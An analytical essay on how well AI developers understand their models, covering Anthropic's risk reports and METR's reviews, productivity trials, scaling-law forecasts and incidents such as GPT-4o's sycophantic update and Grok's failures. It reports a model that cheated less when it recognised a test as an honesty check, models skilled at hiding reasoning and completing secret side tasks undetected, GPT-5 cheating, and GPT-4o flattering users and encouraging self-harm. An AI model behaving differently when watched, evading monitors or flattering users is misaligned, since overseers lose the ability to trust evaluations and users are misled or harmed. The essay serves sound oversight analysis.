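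Anthropic described a more direct experiment in August. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means that worked, including cheating. The model then cheated more than before on a coding test called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test was measuring honesty. Before the training, this change of framing had made no significant difference. The experiment shows that a developer could give a dishonest model an honesty test and get a reassuring result, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic's released models behave this way, because the researchers deliberately induced the cheating in this one.

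Evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model can hide a bad tendency just by behaving well while it is watched, whereas hiding an ability requires failing deliberately and convincingly. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness might weaken the company's assessment of its alignment. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's own account of an episode in which Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real computer environment was a simulation.

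Mowshowitz identifies a circularity in Anthropic's August argument. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without writing anything down, and concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail. But most of the evidence for the claim comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might recognise those tests and hide what it could do. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's translations of activations into text provide some reassurance, since they don't depend on what the model reveals. He also thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now.

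The claim will probably get harder to defend. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### The survey of 16 staff

Opus 4.6 had saturated or passed Anthropic's automated tests, so the company based its February argument about the risk from automated research mainly on the staff survey. It asked participants whether the model, with better software around it, had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't replace a junior researcher couldn't automate a research department. It wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, and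 rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected in its original review that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

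Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Any misreading by the other 11 would have gone unnoticed, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

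Even 16 clear answers of "no" would be weak evidence. If a share p of comparable staff would say yes, the chance that 16 people picked at random all say no is (1 − p)^16. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.17:

(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the survey is compatible with up to about 17% of comparable staff saying yes. Excluding the person who never answered raises the limit to about 18%. If the initial answers are the better guide, the share is 31% (five of 16), with a 95% range from about 11% to 59%. All these figures assume a random sample, but Anthropic chose participants to get a mix of roles.

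The 17% is also a share of staff, not the probability that the model could become a drop-in researcher. If all 16 participants had thought the probability was 40%, they would all have ticked "<50%", just as they would have if they had thought it was 1%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the same option would still cover both answers. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people give any percentage.

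Anthropic's survey still provided evidence that the automated tests didn't, because the participants used Claude in their own work. They reported that it couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week by itself, and that it didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what mattered most. These observations bear directly on whether it could replace a colleague and are more informative than the vote. The participants were much less consistent about how much the model helped them, with estimates of the productivity gain ranging from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times their normal output. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but METR, which has run controlled trials on how AI affects programmers, doubted that people can judge such effects accurately.

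METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out AI that does all the work of research, when AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing all of it. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. The danger Anthropic described could therefore arise without AI that can fully replace a junior researcher.

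METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It thought the published evidence was inadequate to establish this, and relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence that Anthropic was right, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model.

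Anthropic had better grounds for its conclusion than it published. It privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and more data on the model's abilities, which METR said made a meaningful difference but did not settle the matter. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under an agreement that METR hopes to narrow, but it let METR publish the criticism without redactions.

### Lower confidence, same verdict

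Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview had already rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Benzinga's article on Webull gives the August rating for automated research as "low" too.

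Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as writing in August that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but it chose "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This was sensible, because a company that discovers it was wrong about one thing should be less sure about others. Anthropic also disclosed that it had run some contractors' conversations without its biological-weapons filters, and it retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low".

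Mowshowitz argues that the risk is at least "low" and leans towards "medium", but points out that nobody has strictly defined these words. If "very low" meant less than one chance in 10,000, for example, and "low" meant less than one in 100, outsiders could argue about whether the evidence supported either figure and eventually judge how well calibrated the company was. Without numbers, they can tell only that Anthropic has become more worried.

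Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research as well as its rating. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives the newer threshold. A model reaches it if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition partly answers METR's objection. Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling each person's output, because extra work brings diminishing returns. Anthropic thinks even a fourfold gain in productivity wouldn't be enough to double the pace.

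Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached the doubling threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But the junior-researcher test, which the February argument had mainly relied on, had become less reassuring. According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers now said the model might fully replace junior employees within several months.

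Anthropic said it was less confident because its tests had become saturated. Axios quotes it as writing that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic made similar admissions in its documents throughout the year, including the June system card, where it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

| Date (2026) | Model | Anthropic's verdict | Its stated confidence |
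|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Far from fully automating research | Harder to rule out than for earlier models |
| April | Mythos Preview | Below the AI research threshold | Lower than for any earlier model |
| June | Mythos 5 | Below CB-2 | "Much less clear" than for earlier models |
| August | Model 2 | Below the AI research threshold | Lower than in earlier risk reports |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Below CB-2 | "Some uncertainty" |

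All five verdicts are negative, and Anthropic expressed doubt about every one. In February it said that if it became less confident about Opus 4.6's limits, it would make its risk reports more comprehensive. The August report ran to 186 pages, up from just over 100. But a longer report doesn't make a model safer, and if a verdict keeps losing support, a developer should at some point stop treating it as a reason to carry on as before.

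The exact verdict matters less for biology than for AI research, because Anthropic doesn't wait for CB-2 before it restricts a model. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and gives only vetted users the version with looser ones. If those safeguards work, a mistake about the threshold would do limited damage. Anthropic has less protection against a mistake about AI research, because the danger comes mainly from its own use of its models, which filters for customers don't affect. Mowshowitz reports that by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

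### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI responded differently to similar doubt at least once. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, without waiting for a test to prove the danger. That response is safer when tests are becoming less able to rule out danger, though it costs more. One cybersecurity case isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI does the same for other threats.

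OpenAI has also given outsiders a way to check whether a model's low score reflects its real ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, though the review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This was a better check than test scores alone, but it relied partly on OpenAI's answers being accurate and partly on people being able to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist has since said that reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable.

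METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) allows some comparison between Google DeepMind and its rivals, since Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission, but not how each company decides before a release that a model is below a threshold for weapons or hacking. Google's decisions about those thresholds might rest on far better evidence than a survey of 16 people, or on worse evidence.

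Anthropic's disclosures therefore don't show that it knows less about its models than its competitors do. METR could count the survey's missing answer because Anthropic had shared the questions and details of the follow-up. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, now thinks they reveal a lot of alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. A company that published only its verdict would have looked more confident. But Anthropic isn't fully open. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's November study make it harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

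## Developers' estimates and forecasts compared with measurements

METR doubted the productivity figures from Anthropic's staff partly because of its own 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The AI tools in that experiment are long out of date, but the results are still some of the best evidence on how well people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Developers' estimates of how fast they are progressing depend partly on such judgements.

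### A trial of experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve), who had worked on their project for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

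The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI banned) − 1

The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
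| Programmers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The slowdown was only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. But the programmers, who had just done the work, believed they had saved 20% of their time, which is far outside that interval. The trial was small, the programmers knew their code unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings or that later models would slow people down.

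METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, because both confidence intervals included zero (−38% to +9% for the returning programmers and −15% to +9% for the new ones).

METR thinks these figures probably understate AI's benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A trial that requires people to work without AI becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Other programmers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably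 discouraged some people from taking part. It believes that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys are easier to run, but the answers depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual but add little value because the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

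METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

An AI company can also measure its progress by how quickly its models improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested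 nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the error in each model's score, which leaves out some important uncertainty. Whether a 10-point gain on the index means as much for a strong model as for a weak one depends on what METR assumes about the difficulty of the tasks. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice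 as Fast* (2026). One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make its recent acceleration look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than other developers do.

METR also considered evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a person or program can readily check the answer. According to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak, the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

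METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

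Progress can also speed up because developers find a better training method. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress had accelerated since 2023, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. So even if progress doubles in speed, that isn't enough to show that AI is doing much of the research.

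METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders know less about Anthropic's pace than Anthropic does, but even Anthropic doesn't know it precisely. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, so full publication would not have settled the question.

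### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in October, when they said in company polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji on Slack, a workplace chat service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

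But both numbers could be accurate, because a person can do some tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company as much. Suppose AI makes half the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half. The overall speed-up is then

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

This is an illustration, not METR's model. If AI did its half of the work instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before. For example, an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

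The illustration assumes that people can't make up for slow work in one area by doing more in another. Anthropic's code output suggests that they sometimes can. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. In an analysis of that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that if the other half of their work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. He uses a standard economic formula that allows some substitution:

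research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code, with no change in other work, then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research.

Extra code isn't always useful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code about 1.8 times as long for the same result, and helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People may also write code they don't need because AI makes it easy or fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but some of his METR colleagues disagree. According to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement".

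AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast of Anthropic's speed-up had been too low:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in researchers' work)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace. If they produced 12 times as much, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the high end of METR's range. The formula is only a guess, but it suggests that 12 overstates the staff's total contribution, even if it is accurate for some tasks.

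Better surveys could help explain the difference. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier staff survey with a median answer of 4. It suggests that outsiders run such surveys and focus on employees who understand exactly what each question means.

### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's official estimates were much lower than its employees' and mostly a little lower than METR's.

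| Date (2026) | Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a doubling due to AI |
| August | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just under 2, but possibly more |
| Autumn | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| November | METR's assessment | About 2 overall, 1.9 on the index |

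In April Anthropic estimated how much AI alone had sped up its progress, while the 1.7 and 1.9 figures come from comparing how fast test scores rose, whatever the cause. Infobae attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who knew only the released models couldn't have made that correction.

The August difference was between what Anthropic said publicly and what it said privately. It told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative. KSL's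 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This mattered because Anthropic gives a doubling of the pace as the example in its threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

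Analysts using METR's numbers could disagree about whether AI alone has at least doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.8, or about 2.4.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. Acting on a forecast was sensible, since a company that waits for a clear measurement may not learn that it has crossed a threshold until months later. It also meant that Anthropic didn't have to concede that its existing models had crossed the threshold, as METR's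 Ajeya Cotra believes they had.

Anthropic's official estimates were nevertheless closer to METR's result than some outside forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In this case, insiders with access to the newest models seem to have known more than outsiders, even though they gave exaggerated estimates in polls.

### What scaling laws can predict

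Developers have been better at forecasting a model's loss, its error in predicting text. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

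N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds weights and data. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with ten times the weights and ten times the data would need about 100 times the computing power, and its predicted loss would be about 0.12 lower, at 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power would lower the predicted loss by only 0.06, to 1.75.

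The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a similar formula to accurately predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code before training finished. The prediction was based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how well a model will predict text before spending tens of millions of dollars on it.

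But such a formula assumes that the training method stays the same. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used data from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI also wrote that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Such advances would make forecasts from old data even less reliable.

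The ratio of seven is partly a result of slow progress in the earlier period, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is based on test performance, which also reflects improvements in post-training, while OpenAI's figure measures only how well its base models predict code. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI is accelerating more than Anthropic.

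### Why a falling loss does not show which abilities will appear

A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important ability may affect only a small part of that text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model learns multiplication so well that its loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by only 0.000019, which is too little for a developer looking at that average to notice that the model has learned to multiply.

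In 2022 researchers began to argue about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's accuracy was close to zero in small versions and rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

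Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^5, so as p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, that chance rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers therefore shows a jump even though the model's skill improved gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

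A sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change inside the model. But someone who needs a completely correct answer still finds the small model useless and the large one useful. To forecast when a model will become useful, a developer has to choose the right skill to measure in advance and know how good the model must be at it. This is much easier for arithmetic than for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test.

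OpenAI had some success with this approach. For GPT-4 it also predicted how well the model would do on a set of simple programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist could name the loss at which he expected new transformative abilities to appear, but he could not say what those abilities would be.

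### Leaders' dated predictions

Executives' public forecasts usually don't come with a formula or data. The table covers widely reported predictions from 2023 to 2025 by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Each is about AI-written code, AI doing people's work, or human-level intelligence. By early December 2026, each prediction's deadline had passed or its outcome was already clear.

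| Speaker and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Broadly right |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Partly right |
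| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI would probably be able to work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Too early |
| Altman, February 2025 | An OpenAI model might be the best competitive programmer by the end of the year | Broadly right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months, and might write essentially all of it in 12 | Too early |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI might do half of Meta's software development within a year | Unclear, but too cautious if Meta resembles Anthropic |
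| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights would probably arrive in 2026 | Right, and if anything too cautious |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) supports Amodei's 2023 forecast, since judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes, not an hour. In competitive programming, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at a world final for university teams in September 2025, while the best human team solved 11. That July, however, a human had beaten an OpenAI model in a different contest.

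Musk's forecast is easier to judge, because the best AI agent in October 2025 was not smarter than every human in any ordinary sense. It did professional-quality work on just 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That result also counts against the claim that agents changed companies' output much in 2025, although programmers were using them heavily. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic didn't expect its best model to replace a junior researcher within three months, which suggests that Zuckerberg's forecast was also too early.

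The best-known forecast is Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would write all code within a year, as *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports it. By May 2026, two months after that deadline, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to Mentat. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool in early 2025. Amodei's date was too early, but a forecast of little change at Anthropic would have been much further off.

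Amodei's forecast was less accurate outside Anthropic. Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers submit to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR's February 2026 update on its trial. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, so AI's total share was higher, but AI was clearly not about to write nearly all the world's code the following month. Amodei may have generalised from a company whose engineers had the best tools and strong reasons to use them.

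By contrast, Altman's forecast about new insights was too low. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which is more than the "novel insights" he had predicted. The leaders were better at predicting success on problems with checkable answers than at predicting when AI could do a whole job. METR's measurements at Anthropic have a similar limit, since they cover well-specified tasks but provide little evidence about messy ones.

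Eight predictions are too few to measure anyone's calibration, and words such as "might" and "probably" make it hard to tell how confident the speakers were. Reporters also remember bold forecasts better than dull ones, so even a list chosen by a fixed rule probably makes executives look more reckless than they are. The rule leaves out forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, including some of the most important ones, such as Amodei's "country of geniuses" and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

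## What incidents show developers did not know

Unlike forecasts, which concern models a developer hasn't built yet, incidents involve models it is already running. Investigators can often determine when a system misbehaved or a safeguard failed, and when the company found out. The time between the two is the detection lag, during which the company is wrong about its own product.

An incident can happen because the model does something nobody expected, or because the company is wrong about its own operations, for example when it thinks a filter is running but it isn't. Better interpretability might help a developer predict what its model will do, but it won't show whether the filter is on.

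### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, believing the new version was better. Its automated tests had generally gone well, and so had an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. But the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange from Bloomberg's coverage in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger."

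OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward in training, based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, and training combines the two:

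total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings

The honest answer outscores the flattering one by 0.74 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but loses by 0.68 to 0.72 when w is 0.4. Two changes that each added 0.2 to w would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

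The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. Users complained in public, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. The last promise is probably the most valuable, because a test for sycophancy won't catch other kinds of bad behaviour.

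### Grok and its several explanations

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people in public on X, so its failures are easy to see. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt, and for a few hours Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had only asked about a player's statistics. xAI had relied on a review process to stop unapproved changes to the prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that whoever made the change had circumvented that process. This was a mistake about xAI's own controls, and the model was doing roughly what its instructions told it to. xAI didn't name the person responsible, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for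 chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes, but it promised to monitor Grok constantly and publish its system prompt.

Less than two months later, Grok failed again. Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved it "significantly". After an update went live late on 7 July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. X users probably noticed both failures before xAI did, and the company's promise of constant monitoring had evidently not been enough.

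xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, gave several explanations for the July posts. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then blamed the update, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the trained network underneath (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces the post). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to another possible cause, new instructions xAI had published over the holiday weekend that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

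These explanations could all be partly true, since an instruction may bring out something a model learned in training, but they call for different fixes. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, none of which would remove garbage from the foundation model. If Musk was right about that garbage, xAI had released a model whose behaviour it couldn't reliably control through instructions.

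The next version, Grok 4, surprised xAI in ways that had more to do with the model. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when people asked what Grok 4 thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI adjusted the prompts again.

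### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. The company believed its February 2026 risk report covered the main ways someone could misuse its models, but had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate and test Claude's answers, where the classifiers had never run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no logs that could reveal the problem.

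The contractors worked for outside vendors, and many of these vendors did not screen applicants well enough to keep out even someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

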